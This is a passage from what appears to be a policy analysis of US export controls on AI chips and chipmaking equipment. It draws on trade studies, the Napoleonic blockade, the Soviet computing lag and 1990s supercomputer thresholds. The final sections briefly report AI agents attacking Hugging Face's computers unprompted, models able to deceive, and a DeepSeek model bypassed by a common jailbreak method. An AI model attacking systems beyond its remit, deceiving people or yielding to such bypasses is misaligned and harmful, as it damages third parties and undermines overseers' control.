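At the 30% tax, Chinese R&D rises or stays level in five industries but falls in electronics, probably because Chinese electronics manufacturers depend on American components that become more expensive. The added research recovers little of the loss. If Chinese companies could not change their R&D, China's real income would fall by 0.42% instead of 0.39%. In a newer version of the paper, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) again conclude that the controls slow technological progress in both countries.

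This conclusion depends on the assumption that trade in goods spreads knowledge. In a simpler version of the model without that assumption, export controls improve the target's technology, because its companies do more research and lose no foreign knowledge. Chinese chipmakers probably learn much more from foreign equipment and technical support than from finished chips. But Ma, Wang and Zhu's estimate covers whole industries, so it can't distinguish the effect of a ban on chips from that of a ban on the machines that make them.

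The paper's policy advice depends on what the United States wants. If the country cares only about its own income, it should subsidise many high-technology exports to China, because a larger market pays for more American research. If it also wants to reduce China's income, it should tax exports so heavily that they stop. American income would still rise by 1.4%, about 2.5 percentage points less than with the subsidies.

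Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation*, found that Chinese companies more exposed to US import tariffs filed fewer patents. But tariffs take customers away from Chinese companies, whereas a ban on selling American chips to China gives Chinese chipmakers more customers. Studies of the tariffs therefore shouldn't count as evidence that export controls reduce Chinese chipmakers' research.

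### Chinese companies on the Entity List

Studies have reached different results on whether being placed on the U.S. Entity List increases a company's research. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* used 2017 to 2022 data on companies traded on mainland Chinese stock exchanges and found that being placed on the list significantly raised both patent applications and R&D. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched companies on the list with similar companies not on it over 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in R&D.

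The disagreement may come from the choice of comparison group. If the US government tends to list companies that are already growing quickly, comparing them with loosely matched companies will show a large response, and closer matching will remove much of it. Closer matching had the same effect on the R&D result in the study of the 2007 rule. Listed companies may also lose joint projects with American researchers, which would reduce their patents even if they spent more.

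A listing can also benefit other Chinese companies. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that when a Chinese company was added to the list, the share prices of its Chinese suppliers rose by about 3.5% more than expected. Its suppliers and competitors later innovated more, especially the state-owned ones. After the 2007 rule, the measured response had come mainly from private companies, though that study included too few state-owned ones to show much about them. If competitors also respond, studies that use them as a comparison group will underestimate how much the listed companies changed.

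Most of these data end in 2022 or earlier, so they can't show what the October 2022 controls did to Chinese productivity. Trade statistics are available sooner. KIEP's *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China* found that China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell by 32.5% after those controls. The fall was sharpest in regions with advanced factories and foreign-owned plants, such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's, so the figure overstates what Chinese chipmakers lost. Meanwhile, Dutch equipment exports to China rose.

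### American suppliers that lost Chinese customers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers were added to a US control list between 2010 and 2022. In the 31 days around the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% relative to what the wider market would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost about $130 billion. The margin of error is wide. Over a 13-day window, the average fall was 2.7%, with a 95% range from 1.5% to 3.8%.

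Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, compared with similarly sized exporters to China in the same industry. They did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the Chinese ones. They also ended more relationships with Chinese companies that were not on any list, probably because they feared those companies would resell the goods. A narrow restriction can therefore lead an exporter to give up more Chinese customers than the law requires.

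The estimates for revenue and employment may be somewhat too high, because Crosignani and colleagues excluded the 17 of 156 suppliers whose share price was hurt more by a later listing of a customer than by the first. They report similar but less precise results with all 156 included.

The Chinese targets adjusted more easily. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed, and they seem to have bought more from their existing suppliers in other countries. But a count of suppliers does not measure their quality, so it would be the same even if a Chinese company had replaced an American chipmaker with a much weaker domestic one.

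Crosignani and colleagues found no clear drop in the American suppliers' capital investment, but they did not measure R&D. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* measured R&D spending at 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. It classified the companies as affected or unaffected by the controls based on their earnings calls. Affected companies spent 68% more on R&D in the two years after October 2022 than in the two years before, while the others spent 27% more. After the 2019 Huawei listing, both groups had increased R&D spending by about 30%.

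As CSIS suggests, the AI boom is almost certainly the reason the figures for 2022 link lost Chinese sales to a 41-percentage-point increase in R&D. The controls cover the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, so the affected companies also had the most to gain from the boom. They might have spent even more on research with full access to China, but the study does show that they could lose sales there and still increase research rapidly.

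Other sources expect or find more harm. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that innovation declined among American suppliers whose Chinese customers were added to the Entity List. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models American chipmakers losing access to Chinese commercial markets, and argues that lower revenue could reduce their R&D. That is plausible for a company with few other customers, but less so for one like Nvidia, as long as it can sell all its advanced chips elsewhere.

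### The Napoleonic blockade and French cotton

The best evidence that a temporary cut-off can create a lasting competitor comes from France during the Napoleonic Wars. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) studies mechanised cotton spinning, an industry in which Britain led the world. French spinners could not compete with British ones when the wars began in 1803. Over the next decade, the wars made British yarn much harder to get in some parts of France than in others, especially after Napoleon declared a blockade in 1806 to keep British goods out of continental Europe. When the blockade began, French machine-spun yarn still cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

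The blockade worked far better in the north of Europe than in the south. British merchants had shipped goods straight across the Channel, but now had to smuggle them through ports such as Gothenburg in Sweden or Gibraltar and Malta in the Mediterranean. Goods now reached northern France, which is close to Britain, by a long detour, while the route to the south changed much less. The comparison is useful because nobody had chosen the northern regions for their promise in cotton.

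In a 2015 version of the study, Juhász measured the change with shipping records and estimated

S = (regional constant) + (year constant) + γ × ln D

for 88 French departments in 1803 and 1812. S is the number of mechanical spindles per thousand inhabitants and D is the distance to London along the routes in use, with sea travel counted as cheaper than land travel. The estimate of γ was about 33. If the distance doubled for one department and stayed the same for another, the first would gain about 23 more spindles per thousand people. Across the French Empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million.

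Juhász looked for other explanations. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which competed less with British imports, did not shift towards the better-protected regions. Differences in water power, coal, literacy or access to large cities did not explain the result either.

The regions that gained spindles under protection roughly kept their advantage as the industry expanded. Each extra spindle that protection had brought to a department by 1812 meant two or three more there in 1840 and five or six more in 1887, while French spinning as a whole grew about threefold by 1840 and fivefold by 1887. The original machines can't explain this, because they wore out in about ten years. Spinning companies in these regions were also more productive in 1840. The wider benefit was less durable, since industrial output per person was higher in these regions in 1860 but not detectably so by 1896.

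The south's experience matters just as much for the argument over chip sales. Southern departments had some of the largest spinning industries in 1803, but British yarn kept arriving through Spain and the Mediterranean. Some mills went bankrupt, and by the late nineteenth century cotton spinning had almost disappeared there. This supports Jensen Huang's argument that continued sales can keep a competitor from growing, although southern mills lacked the kind of government support that Chinese chipmakers have.

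The study has two main weaknesses. First, protection never fully ended, because France and Britain put tariffs on each other's cotton goods after the war. The lasting differences between French regions therefore don't prove that French mills could survive open competition. Exports suggest that some could, since France went from net importer to net exporter of cotton goods, and cotton reached 7.5% of its exports by 1828. Second, the long-run estimates rest on a fairly weak statistical link between the detours and spinning capacity in 1812, so the exact numbers are less certain than the overall pattern.

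### Whether the result applies to chips

Until 1843, Britain banned the export of spinning machinery and the emigration of engineers and skilled workers, but French mills still grew. The French case therefore combines a protected market with an equipment ban, much as China's does today.

The ban was much easier to get around than today's controls on lithography. An early spinning machine cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and many French mills still ran theirs by hand. Before the wars, the French government had sent spies to Britain for designs and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders. One businessman in Toulouse recruited 12 engineers from Britain to build a mill, and some of them later moved to other French companies. By 1803 French manufacturers knew how to build the machines but couldn't make yarn cheaply enough to compete, an obstacle that protection removed.

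China is in a similar position in packaging and software, so a protected market should help there, as it helped the northern mills. But China still lacks an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine it can use in production, and customers can't provide one. Juhász warns that protection is likely to work poorly where the conditions for an industry are missing.

The blockade also led mainly to more spinning, and departments with more protection did not shift faster to the newer type of machine. If China followed the same pattern, it would make many more chips near SMIC's present technical level. That would help its developers run models for many users but leave them behind in the largest training runs.

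Juhász told the American Economic Association that her result is a poor argument for protecting young industries today, because multinational companies now move technology and people around the world so easily that countries may catch up without protection. Export controls are meant to stop that movement. Tighter controls make China's position more like that of France under the blockade, so her warning applies less.

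### Why the results don't convert into months of AI delay

The studies mostly agree that restrictions disrupt trade and that companies on both sides change their business partners. They disagree less about Chinese technology than they seem to, because they measure different things. Liu and colleagues count research and patents, while Ma, Wang and Zhu also count what China stops learning from abroad, so research can rise while technology falls. The French evidence covers a much longer period, and a restriction could weaken an industry in the first few years but leave it stronger after 20.

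The studies don't provide the rate of progress needed to convert these results into delays. In Ma, Wang and Zhu's model, a 30% export tax leaves Chinese electronics with 2.2% fewer ideas. If the stock of ideas grows by 2% a year, China reaches any given level about 13 months late. If it grows by 10% a year, the delay is less than three months. Ma, Wang and Zhu assume that the stock of ideas grows as fast as the population, which may be reasonable for a whole economy over decades but not for AI.

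The studies of companies also don't measure how long restrictions delay AI developers. More patents at a Chinese supplier shorten that delay only if they lead to more or better chips and those chips reach a developer who needs them, and each step can take years. The AI frontier also depends on a handful of developers, and an average over thousands of importers can't show how long any one developer had to wait for enough compute.

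## Historical cases of restricted computing

Governments have restricted access to computers before, with the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc and with American limits on high-performance computers from the 1990s on. Averages over thousands of companies don't measure how losing that access affects a single industry. Records of individual machines make it easier to separate the effect of a restriction from the rival's own strengths and weaknesses.

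### How analysts measured the Soviet lag

From about 1950 the United States and its allies restricted sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal agreement on lists of goods that members would not export without approval. CoCom had 17 members and ended in 1994, according to The Insider. Smaller computers were often approved with conditions on their use, but the largest were not. In 1977 Washington blocked the sale of a $13 million Cyber 76 computer. Time reported that Moscow had spent three years trying to buy it for a weather-forecasting system.

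The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the Soviet lag as the number of years between an American company's first delivery of a civilian product and a Soviet factory's first delivery of one that did the same job. Copying made the products easier to match. Ryad, the Soviet bloc's main family of large computers, followed IBM's designs closely enough to run much of IBM's software.

| Type of equipment | Soviet lag in years |
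|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |

The date of a first delivery is a poor guide to how many computers a country has. The CIA thought the mainframe lag would be about four years longer if it also accounted for quantity, quality and value for money. By the end of 1981, customers worldwide had almost 100,000 PDP-11s, a popular American minicomputer. Soviet officials hoped to make 1,000 machines a year in the series that included copies of the PDP-11. Today's benchmark comparisons have the same limitation, because they date a country's best model but don't measure how many people can use it.

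The Soviet Union had started out much closer to the frontier. Its first electronic computer of the modern type began operating in 1951, two years after Britain's, according to Goodman (1979), *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*. By the mid-1970s, Soviet general-purpose computers were about seven years behind, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980). The National Academies' review *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987) put the average lag at five to ten years for most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and found no sign that it was closing.

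### How much of the lag the embargo caused

Much of the gap opened because Soviet leaders did not want many computers. According to Goodman, the Soviet industry built machines for scientists and engineers and saw little need for data processing, which made computers a mass product in the West. The technical secrets of the transistor spread quickly through the West, yet the main Soviet military computer did not get transistors until late 1964. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 machines of this line in about 15 years, while IBM built over 14,000 of its comparable 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them. Moscow also restricted its own specialists' foreign travel, which limited their chances to learn.

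In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc changed course and decided to copy the IBM 360. The project took as long as IBM's development of the original had. Copying reduced the risk of a failed design and gave access to software that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars, but it made a delay unavoidable. IBM began delivering the 360 in about 1965, and the first Ryad models went into production from 1972, after IBM had moved on to the 370. If copying a machine takes seven years, a country that only copies will stay at least seven years behind, with or without an embargo. The National Academies panel similarly thought that dependence on outdated Western designs might have preserved or even widened the lag.

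The causes the CIA listed in 1985 for the Soviet lag in computing were almost all domestic. Managers had production quotas to meet and little reason to risk new technology. Secrecy led institutes to duplicate one another's work, and officials worried that computers would weaken their control over information. Users often got little from the machines they had. Goodman quotes a Soviet account of an institute in Uzbekistan that ran its Ryad computer for three hours a day instead of the standard 15, in a room without air conditioning, where it kept overheating.

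The embargo did not stop a Japanese company from selling the Soviet Union a complete plant for a type of computer memory, which it handed over in Yerevan in December 1976. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, under 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company stopped making that kind of memory in the same year.

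The embargo may still have had some effect. The CIA also expected that complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West would narrow particular gaps, at least for a while. In *High-Performance Computing*, a joint paper by American and Russian specialists, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) blame the Soviet lag on the country's political and economic system and its weak chip industry, but add that security policies on both sides forced Soviet designers to work largely alone. They report that Soviet and Russian factories never reliably mass-produced chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western factories were putting over a million on a chip. CoCom restricted much of the equipment that might have helped.

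The embargo probably delayed Soviet computer users more than Soviet computer makers. Weather forecasters who could not buy a Cyber 76 had to wait years for a domestic machine of similar power, even if blocking the sale did little to change how fast Soviet factories improved. The same distinction applies to Chinese AI developers and chipmakers today.

Historians and policy analysts still disagree about the embargo's overall effect. Leese (2023) presents it as part of an American strategy that put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. A Hoover Institution paper on the lessons for China suggests that differences in how countries organise research may do more for the American lead than any export restriction. The Soviet record fits the second view better, at least before the 1970s. For later years, nobody has a credible estimate of how much the embargo contributed to the American lead, because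 no similar planned economy had free access to Western technology.

The embargo also leaked. In the late 1970s, Soviet agencies met more than 3,500 specific requests for Western equipment and documents in five years. By the Soviets' own estimate, about 70% of the items they obtained were under export control. The measured lag therefore reflects an imperfect embargo, and a stricter one might have caused a longer lag.

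The Soviet case also shows that a protected market doesn't guarantee learning. Soviet computer makers had been sheltered from most foreign competition for decades, but they made too little to gain much experience. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. If cumulative output differed by the same factor, a learning rate of 20% would make a Soviet chip about four to nine times as expensive as a foreign one. Soviet factories also had assigned customers who could hardly refuse what they made, whereas French spinners under Napoleon's blockade had to win customers and could go bankrupt.

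### The Bucy report on protecting lead time

By the mid-1970s American officials were reviewing hundreds of export applications a day, most of them for ordinary products. The Pentagon asked a group led by Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, what was worth controlling. The group's report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report. Its main recommendation was to control design and manufacturing know-how more strictly than finished products.

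The group based this on how companies learn from one another. Engineers who take a finished chip apart can see what it does but rarely discover how to make it reliably. They can learn nearly everything from someone who builds them a factory, trains their staff and answers their questions for several years. The report ranked 17 ways of transferring technology, with complete factories and licences that include extensive teaching at the top, and product sales and trade exhibitions near the bottom. It made an exception for "keystone" equipment, a machine that completes a production line whose other parts are easy to buy. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines fit that description well.

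Bucy's group called technological lead time "extremely perishable" because the leader has to find each improvement itself, while the follower benefits from both its own work and ideas from abroad. Gan's catch-up model has terms for both. The group therefore advised officials to compare the leader's position with the rival's current practice and rate of progress. If both were improving the same technology step by step, the gap would shrink despite any controls, and the aim was to keep a useful lead for a while. If the leader had made a breakthrough that the rival had not, officials should withhold all its key elements. The group also thought that controls were most effective at slowing the spread of fast-changing technologies.

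These conclusions rest on the judgment of industry executives and officials, not on measurements. Members from Texas Instruments, General Electric and other exporters stood to gain from easier product sales, though they could also have earned money from the factories and licences they wanted to restrict. The four subcommittees, which covered airframes, jet engines, instruments and chips, independently reached much the same ranking, which makes it somewhat more credible.

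Later events supported one part of the argument better than the other. The National Academies panel agreed in 1987 that copying advanced chips by taking them apart was generally unproductive. But the Soviet Union kept lagging in computing. A follower catches up only if it can do its own research and absorb what it learns, and the Soviet industry did both poorly.

Applied to AI, the Bucy report's reasoning supports controls on chipmaking equipment and technical support, but it doesn't imply that chip sales are harmless. Bucy's group wanted officials to judge a product by what it lets the buyer do. Although Huawei can learn little about manufacturing from an AI chip, Alibaba can use it to train a model the day it is installed.

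### Thresholds for high-performance computers

After the Cold War, the main problem was deciding which computers were powerful enough to control. US rules measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In the early 1990s, a computer needed a licence if it exceeded 12.5 MTOPS, about the level of a common desktop with Intel's 486 chip. According to the Washington Monthly, by the summer of 1993 companies were preparing computers with new chips that reached 200 MTOPS, 16 times the limit. That September, the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS.

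To put later decisions on a firmer basis, the government turned to a study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*. Goodman was the historian of Soviet computing cited above. Their method looks for two limits:

- The lower limit is the performance that buyers can reach anyway, by buying from other countries, combining smaller machines, or obtaining models too common to track.
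- The upper limit is the lowest performance at which a dangerous use, such as designing a weapon, becomes practical.

A threshold is useful only between the lower and upper limits. Below the lower limit, it burdens exporters without stopping anyone, and above the upper limit, it lets through dangerous machines. If the lower limit rises past the upper one, no threshold can restrict the dangerous use. In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer also required that some country of concern have the skills to pursue that use, because a fast computer is of little help to a country that lacks the scientists or test data to build the weapon.

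The gap between the limits was narrow. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the 1995 study found that important military uses clustered at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or more, and that controls below 7,000 would cost too much and become less and less effective. From early 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia could buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence. By January 2002 the limit was 190,000, 27 times as high, having doubled about every 15 months on average. If the performance available to these buyers rose at that pace from 7,000, it passed 10,000 in less than eight months.

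This estimate is rough because the limit also moved for commercial and political reasons. GAO criticised the study for offering too little evidence that computers below its lower limit were uncontrollable, and for not assessing what countries of concern could do with them. Officials who overestimate what buyers can get will remove controls too early.

The lower limit rose quickly because designers had learned to build large computers out of many ordinary processors. Goodman and colleagues noted in 1994 that factories made these chips in volumes of 100,000 or more and that a suitcase could hold hundreds of them. They warned that rules might be obsolete before the government published them. The software that made the processors work together was harder to get. Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on its own, and the hardware was nearly useless without such software. A rival could therefore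 reach a given theoretical speed well before it could use that speed.

The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) listed eight signs that a computer had become a commodity and was therefore hopeless to control, and proposed to stop controlling any product that showed six. The signs included total production of at least a million, a price below $25,000 and suppliers in at least two countries outside CoCom. Nvidia's AI chips are small, numerous and, at the prices in the largest alleged smuggling case, cheaper than $25,000, so they differ from a commodity mainly in having so few suppliers.

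The same group proposed that controls on computers should expire automatically unless an agency objected. Controls might last two years for a product that cost $4,000 or less and ten years for one that cost over $1 million. The group treated manufacturing equipment differently, because the machines stay useful much longer and withholding them limits a country's ability to build an industry.

### The 2015 refusal and the Sunway TaihuLight

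In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer in Guangzhou that was then the fastest in the world. The Commerce Department also put the Guangzhou centre and three other Chinese institutions on the Entity List, because it believed their supercomputers were being used for nuclear weapons research. In June 2016 another Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place in the world ranking. It performed 93 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on the standard test, almost three times as many as Tianhe-2, and all its processors were Chinese designs.

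China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer is unlikely to have been a direct response to the US refusal to export chips, though critics of export controls often present it as one. A new processor takes years to design, and TaihuLight came out only about 16 months after the Entity List decision. An earlier Sunway supercomputer had used Chinese processors in 2011, so the refusal can't have started the programme, though it may have strengthened support for it.

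Tianhe-2 is a better test of the delay. Its operators had planned the Intel upgrade for 2015 and eventually installed Chinese accelerator chips instead, about two years late. The delay for China as a whole was probably a year or less, since TaihuLight had reached a similar speed in the meantime. A restriction can therefore delay the institution it targets much longer than it delays the country.

TaihuLight showed that Chinese engineers could design a competitive processor and make tens of thousands of them work together, but it showed much less about manufacturing. Its builders did not say who made its 40,960 processors or by what process. Even if only ten chips on each wafer had worked, the machine would have needed about 4,100 wafers, which SMIC's most advanced lines could process in under three days at the end of 2025. A government that wants one prestigious computer can tolerate low yields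 and high costs that a company selling a million chips a year can't.

TaihuLight also had little memory bandwidth for its speed, a weakness that matters for AI. At launch, it was slower than Tianhe-2 on a second test that depends more on moving data. Programmers also had to adapt their software to its unusual processor. Chinese AI developers did not adopt such chips in large numbers, and Epoch AI's review found that they went on training nearly all their notable language models on Western hardware. Eight years after TaihuLight, China still had no domestic substitute that most of its AI companies wanted to use.

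### What is different about AI chips

| | Soviet computers, 1970s and 1980s | High-performance computers, 1990s | AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | A new IBM mainframe family after five or six years | Licence limit up about 1.7-fold a year | Best chips up 1.6-fold a year, effective compute 12-fold or more |
| Suppliers | American, then also European and Japanese | Many sellers of standard processors | One leading foundry and one maker of its best lithography machines |
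| Ease of copying | Designs copied slowly, production methods rarely | Machines easy to assemble, software harder | Chips hard to copy, models easier |
| Rival's market | Small, with assigned customers | Varied by country | Over 5 million chips a year, with competing buyers |

Individual chips improve about as fast now as the licence limits rose in the 1990s. The larger change is that developers can do more each year with a fixed amount of compute. Better software could also reduce the compute a weapons designer needed, but AI algorithms have been improving almost threefold a year. In Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's terms, the upper limit now falls while the lower one rises. Suppose a dangerous AI capability takes ten times the compute that a rival can get. If the rival's compute grows 4.1-fold a year and better algorithms cut the requirement 2.8-fold a year, the rival will have enough after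 about 11 months. This is the same delay formula as before, so a threshold for a particular AI danger delays a rival in the same way as any other tenfold loss of compute.

The small number of suppliers helps the restriction. In the 1990s dozens of companies could raise the lower limit by selling a faster processor or a new way to connect old ones. Huawei's newest chip is still only about half as fast as an Nvidia chip from 2022, and the same American rules apply if China tries to buy a better one from another country's designers. CoCom never had such control over its members. Customers could also switch suppliers more easily then. According to a 1988 news story, *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, European manufacturers often chose Japanese components to avoid American paperwork. Today, most of the alternatives to Nvidia for large buyers of AI chips outside China are also American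 and made in Taiwan.

But quantity matters more for AI than it did for supercomputers. A few smuggled machines could meet a particular need in a Soviet laboratory, while a leading AI company needs tens of thousands of chips and the power to run them. This makes chip restrictions harder to evade by smuggling, though Chinese companies have still obtained smuggled chips on a large scale.

Distillation also makes AI models much easier to copy than chips have ever been, so the manufacturing secrecy that Bucy's group considered vital protects the lead in chips better than the lead in AI.

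China's market is the strongest reason to expect a different outcome from the Soviet one. Soviet factories made few computers and their customers had no choice, whereas Huawei has demanding customers who can compare its chips with Nvidia's. China also exports widely and has thousands of engineers who have worked at foreign companies. The Soviet lag lasted for decades largely because of problems that China has avoided or reduced, so its length is a poor guide to how long restrictions on AI chips can hold China back.

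## Scenario studies of how the gained time could be used

If compute restrictions set China back by six months, American companies and officials gain six months to use. Supporters have proposed several uses for the time, some of which conflict. For example, if a country uses its lead to develop AI more slowly, its armed forces can no longer use that lead. Nobody has yet held a long lead in advanced AI, so the evidence consists mostly of scenarios, essays by interested parties and rough arithmetic.

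### What supporters would do with a lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the military case for gaining time. It predicts that a government could deploy a new AI capability, such as coordinating drone swarms, within weeks of getting the model. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure. Instead, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations for defence, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

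A few months may be enough for a defender to repair its software before an attacker gets a similar model. Power companies and hospitals would need longer because they update their systems slowly.

Anthropic also wants democracies to use the time to set international rules for AI, and expects a large lead to attract allies to American systems. It does not specify the rules or estimate how long they would take to negotiate. Governments usually need years to agree on international rules, so a short lead would help mainly where negotiations are already well advanced.

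The gained time could also be used to secure the AI laboratories. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) points out that a lead is of little use if China can steal the model's parameters and catch up immediately. Frontier developers are not on course to prevent such theft by a determined state, and Parrack thinks they would probably need government help.

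A lead could also be used in bargaining. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to seek an agreement that binds both sides, and to be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI development to get it. The threat works only if China believes Washington would relent in return for a deal. Someone who values restrictions for the military advantage would not want to trade them away.

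The last use is pacing, which Dario Amodei and several others now support. It is the only one that deliberately uses up the lead.

### How large a gap Anthropic's lead would need

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming the economy and the balance of power. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up for this by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

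Anthropic does not calculate the 12 to 24 months in the paper. It argues that the lag would grow if Washington stopped smuggling, renting and distillation and tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment, and would keep growing as America's compute advantage led to better algorithms. Its only figure for the resulting compute gap is an outside study's estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

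The delay formula gives the gap in effective compute that such a lead would require if both sides grew equally fast. This gap includes any difference in algorithms.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap for a 12-month lead | Gap for a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 4.1-fold | 17-fold |
| 12-fold | 12-fold | 144-fold |
| 50-fold | 50-fold | 2,500-fold |

An 11-fold compute gap gives a lead of 11.6 months at 12-fold annual growth, just short of Anthropic's range, and 7.4 months at 50-fold growth. To lead by 24 months at 12-fold growth, American developers would need algorithms 13 times as efficient as China's in addition to this compute gap.

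Other writers' figures suggest the faster growth rates. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution wrote in November 2026 that the United States had about seven times China's compute and a lead of six to nine months. If compute explains the whole lead, this implies growth of 13- to 49-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a longer lead of one to two years. That would require growth of only 3- to 10-fold a year, which is slower than growth in the recent past.

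The lower end of Anthropic's range looks more plausible if the restriction also slows China's growth. Anthropic measures the lag by how long China would take to match the American models of 2028, which it says would not happen until 2029 or 2030. If China's effective compute grew 6-fold a year instead of 12-fold, it would need 16 months to cross an 11-fold gap.

Reaching 24 months by 2028 would be much harder. A lag measured by looking back can't grow by more than a month each month, even if the follower makes no progress. If China was six months behind in December 2026, it would have to make no progress until June 2028 to be 24 months behind. To be 12 months behind by then, it would have to advance at two-thirds of the American pace.

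A one-year lead in 2028 would take severe restrictions and much less distillation at the same time. As a rough check, in Gan's catch-up model, halving both China's research compute and its diffusion would eventually raise a six-month lag to between 13 and 17 months, but the lag would take about two to two and a half years to reach 12 months. A one-year lead in 2028 is therefore possible, but closer to the best case than to the expected outcome.

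### Anthropic's interest in the outcome

Anthropic would profit from the policy it recommends. In its favourable scenario, Chinese AI companies win almost no customers outside a small group of autocracies, which would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the AI race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

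Anthropic's paper could still be right, and its safety argument for a lead has some independent support. The paper cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety results. But the figure of 12 to 24 months is Anthropic's own judgment, and a company in its position has good reason to prefer a high one.

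### Amodei's plan to slow down behind export controls

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

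Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

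He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time could not act independently or deceive anyone in a meaningful way. Current models can, so researchers can study how such faults arise and how to prevent them. He thinks an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time would also let the public decide how it wants AI to be used.

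*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's essay as arguing that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, or those projects will pull ahead. Export controls are part of the plan because restrictions on chips, chipmaking equipment and rented compute lengthen that lead and so allow a longer slowdown. By this reasoning, a restriction that delays China by three months gives American safety researchers up to three more months.

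The limit may be too strict, because a slower leader also gives the follower less to copy. Suppose China is six months behind and American companies drop to half speed. If China's progress were all its own, it would catch up in 12 months, and the slowdown would gain six months, the same as the original lead. In the version of Gan's model where diffusion supplies 41% of China's initial progress, catching up takes 25 months, so the slowdown gains over a year. If diffusion supplies 80%, China never catches up, because its own research is slower than that of even the slowed American companies.

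Compute restrictions could make a large difference in the middle case. Halving China's research compute would slow its own research to less than half the leader's normal speed, so it would no longer catch up, though the remaining gap would be small. This is a stronger argument for combining pacing with restrictions than the three-for-three exchange above. It depends on American companies slowing down together and on no one stealing their best model.

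In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, Amodei rejects a complete pause and repeats that the United States should hold "the line on export controls" while it seeks an understanding with China. He now proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, describes how the last part has changed. In September Amodei was considering either a cap on the compute that companies use to improve their models or a rule that blocks a model above some level of capability until its safeguards are good enough. He now prefers the rule, because it rewards companies for making models safer. Anthropic has also begun a voluntary version of the speed limit, in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.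 Even four such waits a year would use up less than two months of the lead.

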